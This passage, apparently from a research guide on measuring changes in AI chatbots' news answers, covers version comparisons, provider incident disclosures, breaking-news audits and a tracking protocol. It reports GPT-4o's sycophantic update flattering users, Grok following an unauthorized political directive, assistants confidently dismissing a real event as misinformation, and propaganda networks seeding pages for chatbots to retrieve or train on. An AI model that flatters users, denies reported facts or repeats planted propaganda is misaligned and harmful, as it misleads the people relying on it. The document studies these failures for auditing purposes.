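The 50 changed answers are few enough for people to read. In this example, they might divide as follows:

| Subject | Breaks | Fixes | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 17 | 1 | −16 |
| Economy and business | 5 | 10 | +5 |
| Wars and disasters | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Sport and culture | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Total | 32 | 18 | −14 |

Nearly all the breaks are in the election questions. If 15 of those 17 turn out to be refusals, the new version may contain as much information about elections as the old one but be more likely to refuse questions about them. Readers should also sort the changed answers by fault, such as outdated facts, a different source or an ignored correction, because each fault suggests a problem in a different part of the product.

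If the new version had fixed 14 more answers on the economy, both versions would have scored 88% and McNemar's test would have shown no difference, but voters would still have been getting refusals. A tracker should therefore test each subject as well as the total, and define the subjects before seeing the results.

Kübler and colleagues propose two tests for these different cases. The *pooled* test adds up all the breaks and fixes, and works best when a decline affects every subject a little. The *max drop* test calculates (b − c)/√(b + c) for each subject and takes the largest value, here 16/√18, or 3.8, for elections. Software then simulates coin tosses for all four subjects many times and counts how often the largest value is at least that high. This accounts for researchers having picked the worst subject after looking at all of them.

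### Comparisons that isolate one part

If two versions answer differently in the same hour, the difference could still have any of several causes, since a provider may release a new model together with new instructions and a new search tool. Researchers can narrow down the cause by changing one part at a time.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version and default version, same hour | Questions, date, web | The provider has pointed the default to another version |
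| One pinned version in May and June, search off, control questions | Questions, version name | A change behind the name, or in the tracker's own software |
| Search on and search off, in May and June | Questions, version name | A change in search or the web, if only the search-on score moves |
| Old and new versions reading the same stored pages | Questions, pages | The new version uses evidence differently |
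| Old and new system prompts with one version | Questions, version, pages | The instructions caused the change |
| App and API, same hour | Questions, date, web | The consumer product adds something, or runs another model |

The search comparison needs scores with and without search, from both before and after the change. Suppose a version scores 90% with search and 55% without it in May, then 82% and 54% in June. The score with search fell by eight points and the score without it by one, so about seven points of the decline probably come from the search results or how the model uses them. This works only if the score without search starts high enough to show a decline. On open questions about that morning's news, it may already be close to zero, so it would barely change even if the model got worse. The panel therefore needs some questions on older events that the model can answer from training.

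The unexplained step changes of 2024 showed that control questions help only if they resemble the news questions. Comparing versions on stored pages is useful because models do not always follow what they find, so two versions can read identical pages and give different answers. In the February 2026 test by Suzgun and colleagues, 8.2% of all errors, and 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's, came from a model putting its own reasoning or prior beliefs ahead of the evidence.

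### Splitting a decline between the model and the pages

Suppose an assistant scored 80% in May and 75% in June. Between the two rounds, the provider released a new model, and the assistant also began to find different pages. If the tracker saved the pages from both months and both models are still available, it can test all four combinations:

| | Pages from May | Pages from June |
|---|---|---|
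| Old model | 80% | 72% |
| New model | 84% | 75% |

The new model does better than the old one with either set of pages, by four points with May's and by three with June's. Switching from May's pages to June's costs the old model eight points and the new one nine. Averaging each pair gives:

effect of the model = ½ [(84 − 80) + (75 − 72)] = +3.5 points

effect of the pages = ½ [(72 − 80) + (75 − 84)] = −8.5 points

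Together these make up the five-point decline. The new model had improved the answers, but anyone who looked only at the totals would have blamed it for the decline.

Researchers average the pairs because the result depends slightly on which change they count first. Starting with the model gives a gain of four points and then a loss of nine, while starting with the pages gives a loss of eight and then a gain of three. The one-point difference is the *interaction*, the extent to which the effect of one change depends on the other. A large interaction would make the averages misleading. If the new model did much better with May's pages and much worse with June's, the average would not describe the model's effect with either month's pages.

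With 400 questions and about 50 changed answers in each comparison, each average effect would have a margin of error of roughly three points. The loss from the pages would be clear, but the gain from the model would be barely distinguishable from zero. The interaction would be far too small to measure.

*Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) splits a gain in a similar way. When a second model revised a first model's answers to a set of hard science questions, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 79.3%. Extra test conditions showed that 14.6 of the 17.7 points came from the second model solving the questions from scratch. The content of the first model's draft added 4.5 points, but that could have been chance (p = 0.095, McNemar's test).

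Researchers can add a third factor, such as the system prompt, but the number of combinations grows quickly. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested all 27 combinations of three kinds of instruction at three levels each, collecting 22,140 answers from five models. A tracker with two models, two sets of pages and two system prompts has eight combinations. Asking 400 questions five times in each produces 16,000 answers and costs about $600 at the sample token prices used earlier.

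### What the stored pages have to contain

The four-way comparison should use questions whose right answer stayed the same between the two rounds, because May's pages cannot contain facts first reported in June. If a death toll rises from 40 to 60 between the rounds, a model reading May's pages will answer 40, and grading that answer against June's answer key would count it as an error.

A model also influences which pages it receives, because it writes the search queries. For this reason, Suzgun and colleagues warn that their error categories do not cleanly separate the search system's errors from the model's. In the example, the new model found June's pages, so part of the 8.5-point loss could come from it writing worse queries, even if the web and the search index had not changed.

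If the old version can still search, one more test separates the effect of changes in the web or the index from the effect of the new model's searches. Suppose the old model scores 80% with May's pages, 78% with the pages it finds itself in June, and 72% with the pages the new model finds in June. Two points of the eight-point drop then come from the web or the index, and six come from the new model's searches. Since queries also vary from one run to the next, the tracker should save several sets of pages for each question.

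Replaying pages may not reproduce what happened inside the assistant. A search tool may pass the model short extracts in a particular order, while researchers may have only the full pages that the answer cited. Suzgun and colleagues could not automatically trace Gemini's redirect addresses to the original pages. Researchers can check the replay by giving the old version its own stored pages. If it scored 80% live but only 73% in the replay, the replay has lost something important, and the four-way comparison will not explain the live result.

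### Pinned versions and retired ones

Version pinning makes these tests possible, although a provider can still change the service behind a version's name. Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes in their hourly checks, 34 of them affecting open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. One of the other three affected Microsoft's Azure endpoint for GPT-4o, while OpenAI's own endpoints showed no changes. If an answer changes at one company but not at another that serves the same version, the cause is more likely to be the service than the model.

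The provider will eventually retire the old version, so the tracker should first run both versions side by side for several weeks and save the answers and pages. After retirement, researchers can no longer test the old model with new pages, but they can still test the new model with the old ones. In the example, they would have 80% for the old model with old pages, 84% for the new model with old pages and 75% for the new model with new pages. This gives a gain of four points from the model and a loss of nine from the pages. They could no longer measure the interaction between model and pages, but they would still know not to blame the model for the overall drop.

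An open-weight model can be a permanent reference because researchers can keep their own copy. They can give it each month's pages along with questions about settled facts. If its score drops, the pages have probably become less useful, since the model hasn't changed. The copy should stay on the same hardware and software because Kübler and colleagues saw small changes when they switched either one. Bad pages may affect it more or less than they affect ChatGPT or Gemini, so its score can show the direction of a change more reliably than the size.

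Consumer apps are harder to compare, because users usually cannot request a dated version. Providers also release many updates in stages. During such a *staged rollout*, the average score is a mixture:

observed score = s × new score + (1 − s) × old score

Here *s* is the share of requests that go to the new version. If the old version scores 88%, the new one scores 68%, and a quarter of requests reach the new one, the tracker will record 83% on average, so a severe change could easily look mild. If the provider assigns whole accounts to a version, a tracker with one account will record either no change or the full 20-point drop. Plotting each account's scores separately makes a rollout visible, but outsiders seldom know *s*.

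### Changes that providers later explained

Four cases in which a provider disclosed a cause provide a test of these methods.

xAI said that someone made an unauthorized change to the prompt for Grok's response bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic (quoted in VentureBeat). Newsday (2025) reported that an xAI employee had made the change and that Grok had kept posting about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to users. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized edit for an incident in February.

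Comparing Grok on X with the Grok API would probably have pointed to the product's instructions as the cause, and control questions on unrelated subjects would have shown how far the effect spread. xAI then began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, which made a more direct test possible. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI removed a directive from Grok's instructions in July, after the chatbot had called itself "MechaHitler". Researchers with a pinned Grok model could run the same questions with and without that directive. The test is necessary because researchers can't reliably predict an instruction's effect from its wording. Patrick Hall of George Washington University told NPR that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts.

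Few products allow this test. Suzgun and colleagues could quote default system prompts for only two of the five newest systems they examined in February 2026, Grok and Claude. A published prompt may also differ from the one in use. One disclosed cause does not explain every odd answer from the same week. When The Decoder reported that Grok had questioned the Holocaust death toll, xAI had not clarified whether the edit of 14 May was responsible.

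**ChatGPT's flattery.** OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, a rollback that took about 24 hours.

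The complete update was therefore in general use with its original instructions for only about two days. A weekly tracker could have missed it. A daily one would have recorded a rollout, the new model, the new model with different instructions and a gradual return to the old one within a week. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance. A panel of plain factual questions might have shown nothing unusual even on the Saturday. Questions with false premises would have been more likely to reveal the change, because they measure whether an assistant goes along with a user's mistake.

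The reversal would have helped researchers, because few other causes can explain answers that change when an update arrives and change back when the provider withdraws it. But no outside comparison could have identified which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI had combined changes that it tested separately, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but they may have caused the problem together. Results from the company's standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off.

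On 9 September 2025, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reported a bug that had affected some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with a greater impact from 29 August. A second bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. A later technical report listed three faults in all. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, Anthropic's systems sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code into some answers, and chose lower-quality responses too often.

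Version pinning would not have protected a tracker, because the faults were in the infrastructure that ran the models. Comparing the app with the API might not have revealed a gap either, since Anthropic listed both the consumer website and the API among the affected services. With stored pages and the same version name, researchers could have ruled out the web and an announced update as causes, though the faults' overlapping dates and different symptoms would have made this difficult. They could not have told a routing fault from a secret change to the model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also notes the difficulty of running the service on three hardware platforms.

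**Claude Code in spring 2026.** The fourth case concerns a programming assistant, but the same kinds of fault could affect news answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints to three changes:

| Change | Dates | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| A bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning in sessions left idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
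| An instruction to keep text short | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

A tracker that compared 1 March with 12 April would have missed all three changes, because none was in force on either date. A tracker that starts a new chat for every question, which otherwise keeps the conditions constant, would also have missed the bug. Anthropic had trouble reproducing the problems at first, partly because an unrelated display change hid the bug in most sessions.

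The third change came out on the same day as Opus 4.7, so an outsider comparing the old product with the new one could have blamed the new model. Anthropic separated the two effects by removing lines from the system prompt and testing both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. In one evaluation, the new instruction caused a 3% drop with either model. This is a real example of the four-way comparison, with the instruction in place of the pages. The choice of questions also mattered, because weeks of earlier testing on a narrower set had found no decline. The API was unaffected, so outsiders who compared it with the product could have suspected the product's own settings.

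In these four cases, outside comparisons could often have identified the part of the system that changed, but seldom the exact fault and never the motive. The explanations come from companies with reputations to protect, and outsiders could not check most of them. These explanations are still better evidence than guessing the cause from a graph, especially when a company gives dates that researchers can compare with stored answers.

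### When a change coincides with the news

A provider may change an assistant because of an event, as Google did before the 2024 elections. But when a change coincides with an event, the timing alone is weak evidence that the event caused it. This applies to both the 2024 step changes and the shifts in refusals in AI Watchman. Cen and colleagues often could not trace a shift to a specific cause, though they wrote that debates or scandals might have prompted developers to change their safeguards.

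Changes in an assistant's answers often coincide with major news stories by chance, because important subjects are often in the news. Suppose a subject has a major story in three weeks out of ten, and a tracker detects ten real changes on such subjects, none of them connected with events. On average, three will fall in a week with a major story, and there is a 97% chance that at least one will. Researchers who look for matching stories only after they see the changes will usually find at least one.

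An event can also change an assistant's answers without any action by the provider, because searches return new pages. Researchers can rule this out by testing the same version with search off or with pages saved before the event. Even if the model did change, the provider may have changed it for a reason other than the event. For example, GPT-5's abortion refusals may have a medical explanation.

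If exact timestamps show that the answers changed before the event, the change was not a reaction to it. If the event came first, the type of change matters, because a company can edit a system prompt within hours, as OpenAI did on the Sunday night of its rollback, but needs longer to train and test a new model. A model released the morning after a debate was almost certainly in preparation before it. Even a prompt edit can go through several weeks of internal testing, as the brevity instruction in Claude Code did.

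A coincidence in timing can easily suggest a motive, as it did with Claude's problems in August 2025. The first bug appeared two days before OpenAI released GPT-5, and as the quality of some answers fell, users suspected Anthropic of deliberately degrading its models. Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand and blamed unrelated bugs (Willison, 2025). A tracker could have dated the decline accurately without showing which explanation was right.

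A change is stronger evidence that the provider reacted to an event if it affects questions about that event but not closely matched questions about similar past events, persists with search off, and appears again after comparable events. Researchers should write down their prediction of this pattern before the next event occurs. A dated prompt edit that names the subject would be better still, and a statement or internal record from the provider would be the most direct evidence of why it acted. Without such evidence, researchers can report only when the answers changed and which causes their comparisons have ruled out.

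## Tracking answers in the first hours and days of an event

An assistant's answers about a new event can change several times in a day, so even a daily tracker will miss much of what people read about it. Early answers are also often wrong, because there are few reliable reports at first and false claims spread before anyone has checked them. Sometimes the assistant answers without searching. A death toll or a suspect's name that was right at noon may also be out of date by evening.

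### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

At about 2 a.m. in Caracas on 3 January 2026 (1 a.m. in New York), US forces attacked Venezuela. A few hours later, President Donald Trump announced on social media that they had captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and flown him out of the country. Many outlets, including Fortune (2026), reported the news that day.

A little before 9 a.m. New York time, almost eight hours after the attack began, Wired asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. Wired said it used the free default versions because most people use them, as quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*.

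ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Gary Marcus, an AI critic whom Wired consulted, quotes more of the answer in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. ChatGPT attributed the "confusion" to sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, and people mistaking sanctions or criminal charges for military action. Perplexity's answer rejected the premise as unsupported by credible reporting, listed Maduro as president "as of late 2025", and suggested that the user had probably seen misinformation. Claude and Gemini answered correctly.

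The answers from ChatGPT and Perplexity were *stale denials*, confident statements, based on outdated knowledge, that a recent event did not happen. A stale denial can do more harm than an ordinary outdated answer because the assistant tells people who have heard accurate news that they were fooled.

Wired called the failures "expected behavior", since a model's knowledge ends at its training cutoff, which for this version of ChatGPT was September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026). When it put Wired's question to ChatGPT again on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the cutoff was not the obstacle. Searches cost money and slow answers down, so providers use automatic routing to choose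 which questions need a search, and on Saturday the routing had apparently failed. Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center takes this to mean that the question got fewer computing resources and so may have been answered from old data.

Wired's own test is the better evidence for this explanation. Two other assistants answered correctly in the same hour, so good reports were already available. The contrast between Saturday and Monday is harder to interpret, because OpenAI may have changed the routing after Wired's article appeared, or ChatGPT may have been searching for only some users all along. Asking the same question twenty times on the Saturday morning would have shown whether ChatGPT always denied the capture or only sometimes.

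The Tow Center considers the failure a "product defect" because OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT will choose to search when a question calls for it, and Perplexity promises real-time information from the web. This position is stronger than Wired's. Wired's description fits a language model on its own, but people were using a product with a search tool, and a question about the capture of a president clearly calls for a search.

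Wired's question also assumed that the event had happened. If the event had been invented, the replies from ChatGPT and Perplexity would have been close to ideal. Suzgun and colleagues found that assistants often accept false premises, and a provider could respond by training its model to challenge surprising claims. If the model does not search before it objects, this training could make it deny more real events because its information is out of date. Trackers therefore need to ask questions with surprising premises, some true and some false.

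### False claims that outrun the checks

An assistant that does search may find pages that are wrong. In June 2025, as part of a monthly series, NewsGuard gave each of 11 chatbots 30 prompts based on false claims. That month's news included the war between Israel and Iran and the shooting of two Minnesota state lawmakers. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, report that 94 of the 330 answers (28.5%) contained the false information, 38 avoided the question and 198 refuted the claim. They attribute the false answers to the run of breaking stories, in which reliable information was often scarce or late. This is plausible, but they do not compare these claims with claims about slower stories, so the size of the effect is unknown.

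The claim that chatbots repeated most was that China had secretly flown a military cargo plane into Iran. Posts on X offered a screenshot from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24 as proof. The flights belonged to Cargolux, a Luxembourg airline partly owned by a Chinese state carrier, and Flightradar24 confirmed that none of the airline's planes had entered Iranian airspace. Six days after the claim appeared, six of the 11 chatbots still presented it as fact. The automated X accounts of Grok and Perplexity had also called it true, and Grok's account wrote that the silent transponder suggested "a secretive operation".

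Many pages covered the flights. An assistant that relied only on established outlets could still have got the story wrong, because The Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au, which NewsGuard rates 75 and 100 out of 100 for trustworthiness, had both run it. NewsGuard got it right by looking up the flight numbers and writing to Flightradar24, but a chatbot cannot call an airline to check a story. Talbot and Olson do not say when Cargolux issued its public denial, so it is unclear whether the six chatbots missed a correction or had none to find.

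Grok's early mistakes are unusually visible because X users can tag it under a post and get a public reply. The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) describes people asking a chatbot to verify claims during the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan, and getting more falsehoods. On 9 June 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted two genuine photographs of National Guard troops sleeping on a floor in Los Angeles. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* reports that a user accused him of sharing fakes and offered a screenshot of Grok's reply as evidence.

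Google's products have presented a fake war image as real and attributed a real one to the wrong event. During the June 2025 war, an AI overview in Google Lens described a frame from the video game Arma 3 as an Israeli fighter jet, "likely during the recent strikes on Iran", according to a fact check in the Northern Times. In March 2026, Gemini told people that an aerial photograph of graves for schoolgirls killed in Iran was taken in Turkey after the 2023 earthquake, as McClure (2026) reports in *A photo of Iran's bombed schoolgirl graveyard went around the world*. Satellite images confirm that the site is in Iran. An assistant that called every picture fake could get full marks from a tracker that tested only fake pictures.

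The British charity Full Fact (2026) asked AI models about false claims and fake images before and after publishing fact checks on them. Several models gave misinformation both times, so a published fact check does not guarantee a correct answer.

Few other organizations could run this test, because an outsider does not know which claims a fact-checker is about to cover. If an answer improves after publication, the cause might be a second outlet's fact check, a model update or chance. Full Fact could narrow these down by also asking, at the same two times, about false claims it has not yet covered. If those answers improve just as much, its own articles probably made little difference.

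### Propaganda written for assistants to find

An *information gap*, often called a data void, is a period or topic for which search finds few or no reliable pages, so anyone who publishes in it has little competition. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) gives the example of a Russian state media report that a Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen had died in a strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025. Denmark's military denied having any such instructor. Before the story, almost everything online under that name was about an obscure 19th-century emigrant, and several chatbots repeated the Russian claim. Sadeghi also reports that chatbots were particularly likely to cite Russian propaganda in Finnish, Danish and other languages with fewer reliable pages.

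Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, which believes Russia is producing such material on an industrial scale. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin posts. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) argues that the articles are meant for machines to read. Researchers call the tactic *LLM grooming*, which means flooding the web with a claim so that language models learn it in training or find it in a search.

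NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. It asked about each claim neutrally, then as if it were true, and finally as someone trying to produce propaganda would. Six of the ten accepted the claim that President Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Trump's Truth Social app in Ukraine, where the app had never been available.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a research note in the Harvard Misinformation Review, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a much less alarming conclusion. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, three covered well-known falsehoods, and five concerned details that appeared only in Pravda stories.

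| | NewsGuard, March 2025 report | Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers repeating the false claim | 151 (34%) | 21 (5%) |
| Answers linking to the Pravda network | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

The two tests differ far more on how often chatbots repeated the claims than on how often they cited the network. Part of the reason is that a third of NewsGuard's prompts were attempts to obtain propaganda. NewsGuard did not report results for these prompts separately. It also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a caveat urging caution. Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts and marking scheme, and for using obscure questions.

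NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the hostile prompts as realistic because propagandists do use chatbots. It adds that anyone who repeats an audit weeks later should expect different answers, because new debunks have appeared and companies have updated their products. This is a fair point about news, and the April test came more than a month after NewsGuard's report, but the same argument would excuse any failed replication. Researchers would need saved answers to the same prompts from both dates to tell whether the chatbots had changed.

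NewsGuard's figures also leave the network's own influence uncertain. Only 56 answers had Pravda links, so at least 95 of the 151 false answers had none. Two of the ten chatbots did not cite sources, which explains some of these. Other Russian outlets had spread the same stories and may explain more. According to Sadeghi, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites by May 2025 but repeated Russian claims from other propaganda sources.

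The averages in the Harvard note are low, but the products differed widely. Almost all the Pravda links came from Copilot, which cited the network in nearly a third of its 104 answers, but Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that repeated the network's false claims. Most answers with Pravda links treated the claims critically, and only four used the links to support a falsehood. However, just one of the other 30 explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

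All 34 links came from the narrow prompts, including NewsGuard's, and none from the prompts about the three well-known falsehoods. Alyukov and colleagues argue that this supports information gaps over grooming, because successful grooming would produce citations across all kinds of prompt. That reasoning works for training, where a flood of articles might change a model's general picture of the war, but it works less well for search. A network that wants assistants to retrieve its pages would succeed first on topics that nobody else covers, so both explanations predict the same pattern. The findings do show that a user has to ask a fairly specific question to encounter this material.

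There is still little evidence about training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later, among billions of others. DFRLab also gave an open Llama model the first sentence of an article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biolabs in Ukraine, and the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. It could not reproduce anything from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. The model's training ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the experiment could not test the Pravda network itself or DFRLab's prediction that its pages "will almost certainly" skew later models.

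Chatbots did fairly well in a more recent test, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods, and the chatbots debunked about three-quarters. NPR also checked whether the first page of ordinary search results contained any relevant link that did not simply repeat the claim. By that standard, search engines failed more often than chatbots, and the AI summaries above search results failed most often. All of the claims had already been fact-checked, and some dated from the previous December, so the results describe a later stage than the first hours. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found more inaccurate answers where dubious sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. This supports the emphasis on information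 gaps, regardless of who fills them.

### A protocol for the first week

Most of what researchers know about early answers comes from tests that began because something had gone wrong. Wired's test attracted attention because two assistants failed, and nobody writes an article about an event that every assistant handled well. A tracker should fix a rule in advance for which events count. For example:

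- Reuters, the Associated Press and Agence France-Presse all report the event within an hour of one another.
- It is a change of national leader, an attack across a border, a national election result, or a disaster with at least 50 deaths.
- It is the first such event in a two-week period.

This rule favours heavily covered stories, where information gaps are smallest. Adding a second group of events, reported by only one agency or only the local press, would show how assistants perform when there is less to find. The two groups' results should be kept separate.

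The tracker measures time from the first report by a listed agency. In the Maduro case, that would be the first agency report of Trump's announcement, some hours after the explosions began. Nobody has time to design a questionnaire at that point, so the tracker needs templates that an editor can fill in with names and places.

| Template | Example from 3 January 2026 | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
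| Open | What has happened in Venezuela today? | Which facts and claims the assistant includes unprompted |
| Direct | Have US forces captured Nicolás Maduro? | Whether the answer is current |
| Event taken for granted | Why did the United States capture Maduro? | Whether the assistant wrongly rejects a true premise |
| Changing detail | How many people died in the attack? | Whether the answer keeps up with new reports |
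| Circulating claim | Are there real photographs of soldiers escorting Maduro? | Whether the assistant repeats a falsehood |
| Similar event that did not happen | Have US forces captured the president of Colombia? | Whether the assistant accepts any dramatic claim |
| Settled past event | When did US forces capture Manuel Noriega? | Whether the assistant itself has changed during the week |

Rounds at about 1, 3, 6, 12, 24, 48 and 168 hours track the story frequently at first and less often later. All assistants should get the questions in the same hour. If the software sends the direct question ten times and the other six questions three times each, each assistant gives 28 answers per round. Four assistants and seven rounds produce 784 answers per event, which cost about $37 at the sample API price used earlier. At the pace that Wang and colleagues used for consumer apps, a round takes about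 34 minutes, and breaking news can change in that time.

Before anyone reads the answers, an editor should save the agencies' latest reports and write down what is established, disputed or unknown at that hour. The marks then depend on what was knowable when the assistant replied:

| Mark | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The answer matches what reliable reports had established | Trump has announced that US forces captured Maduro |
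| Suitably uncertain | The evidence was incomplete, and the answer makes that clear | Pictures are circulating, but officials have not released any |
| Stale denial | The answer rejects a reported event on the basis of old information | Maduro is still president, and the reports are misinformation |
| False detail repeated | The answer presents a false claim as fact, even if the rest is right | A viral image shows soldiers leading Maduro away |
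| Non-response | The answer declines, or does not address the question | My information ends in 2025, and I cannot check |

The right mark for an answer can depend on when the assistant gave it. "Reports of a capture are unconfirmed" might be suitably uncertain in the first hour. A day later, with Maduro in American custody, it would leave the user without the answer, so the marker should count it as a non-response. The example in the last row is unhelpful but does not mislead anyone, so it should not get the same mark as the stale denials that Wired received.

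The cargo-plane story shows why the editor should record the evidence behind a report as well as the outlet. Two established news outlets had published the story, so a key based only on the number of reliable outlets would have marked the false answer correct. But the story rested on a screenshot, and flight records open to inspection contradicted it. The key could have listed the claim as reported but unverified. An answer that attributed the claim to the Telegraph would then have been suitably uncertain, while one that stated it as fact would have been too confident. Once the editor has checked the records, the answer that stated the claim as fact becomes a repeated false detail in the table above.

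### Measuring the correction lag

The *correction lag* is the time from the first reliable report of a fact to the assistant's first stable correct answer. "Stable" needs a definition too. One workable rule is at least eight correct answers out of ten, in two consecutive rounds. Suppose an assistant gives these results on the direct question:

| Hours after the first report | 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 168 |
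|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of ten | 0 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 9 |

The assistant first meets the standard at 12 hours, and the round at 24 hours confirms it. It did not meet the standard at six hours. The improvement could have come five minutes after the six-hour round or five minutes before the 12-hour one, so the tracker knows only that:

6 hours < correction lag ≤ 12 hours

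When an assistant's answers improve between the six-hour and 12-hour rounds, reporting a lag of "12 hours" would usually overstate it, and "nine hours" would imply more precision than the data have. The intervals also distort rankings. Assistants that improved after 5.9 and 6.1 hours would fall into different intervals despite being only 12 minutes apart, while assistants that improved after 6.1 and 11.9 hours would look identical. An extra round at nine hours would halve the six-to-12-hour interval.

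Averages should also be reported as ranges. If an assistant's lags over five events were 0–1, 1–3, 6–12, 6–12 and 24–48 hours, the mean is between 7.4 and 15.2 hours (the averages of the lower and upper limits), and the median is between 6 and 12. If the assistant is still wrong about a sixth event after 168 hours, its lag for that event is "more than 168 hours". Leaving the event out would make the assistant look faster than it is. Including it removes any upper limit on the mean, but the median of the six events is still between 6 and 12 hours, so the median is the better figure to publish.

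When a fact changes, researchers need to time each version separately, starting when it is first reported. Say officials raise a disaster's death toll from 40 to 60 ten hours after the first report. An assistant that answers 40 at 12 hours is two hours out of date. If it answers 60 when next asked, at 24 hours, it began giving the new figure between two and 14 hours after officials announced it. Its earlier answer of 40 at six hours still counts as correct because that was the official toll at the time.

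The dip at 48 hours in the example may be a relapse. An assistant that was right 90% of the time would get six or fewer questions right out of ten only about 1.3% of the time, so chance probably doesn't explain the dip unless several answers relied on the same bad page. The saved record should show whether the assistant gave the four wrong answers after finding an outdated story or without searching. The tracker can then report a lag of six to 12 hours and a relapse at 48 hours.

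When each round collects only one answer, assistants will often seem to relapse from a right answer to a wrong one. Suppose an assistant searches four times out of five and is right only when it searches. After one correct answer at 12 hours, the chance of at least one wrong answer in the three later rounds is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, even though the assistant has not changed.

A chatbot that fails to search can also deny an event, from outdated information, long after it happened. In April 2026 the personal blog In That Howling Infinite published *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a long conversation in which ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture. This is one anecdote, but Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which draws on ten weeks of daily questions, also found chatbots presenting outdated information as current. After the seventh day, a tracker could move the direct question to its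 fixed panel and ask it monthly until new models have learned about the event in training.

Some falsehoods are identified only after the first rounds are over. When EBU Spotlight checked the claim *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*, officials had not yet released any pictures of him in custody, and forged ones were circulating. By 5 January, PolitiFact could compare a viral image of soldiers in fatigues with authentic pictures, which showed that the agents escorting Maduro did not wear fatigues. The image's creator had also said that he made it with AI.

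If a tracker's editors learned of the forgery on Monday, they could search the stored answers from Saturday and Sunday for any that described the scene, and give those a second, dated mark. The search works only if an assistant happened to mention the claim, which is the main reason to include the open question in every round. Answers to it may contain claims that no editor yet knew to ask about.

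## Judging the published trackers

In 2026, one audit found that chatbots answered more than nine in ten questions about voting correctly, and another found that nine in ten of their answers about elections failed. Both findings can be accurate, because the audits asked different questions and counted different faults. Readers need to know how each audit produced its figures before comparing them.

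### What to check first

| What to find out | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Who runs the tracker and who pays | The organization may sell a remedy, work for a campaign or want AI companies to pay for its articles |
| Which questions it asks | Questions built on false claims usually produce far more errors than questions about polling dates |
| How it reaches the assistant | The app and the API can give different answers, as can the same assistant with and without search |
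| How often it repeats a question | A single answer may be a matter of luck |
| Who marks the answers, and for what | Some trackers count only factual errors, while others also count weak sources or missing context |
| What it publishes | Outsiders cannot check a result without the prompts, the answers and the marking rules |
| What stays the same between rounds | New questions, products or marking rules can look like a change in the assistants |

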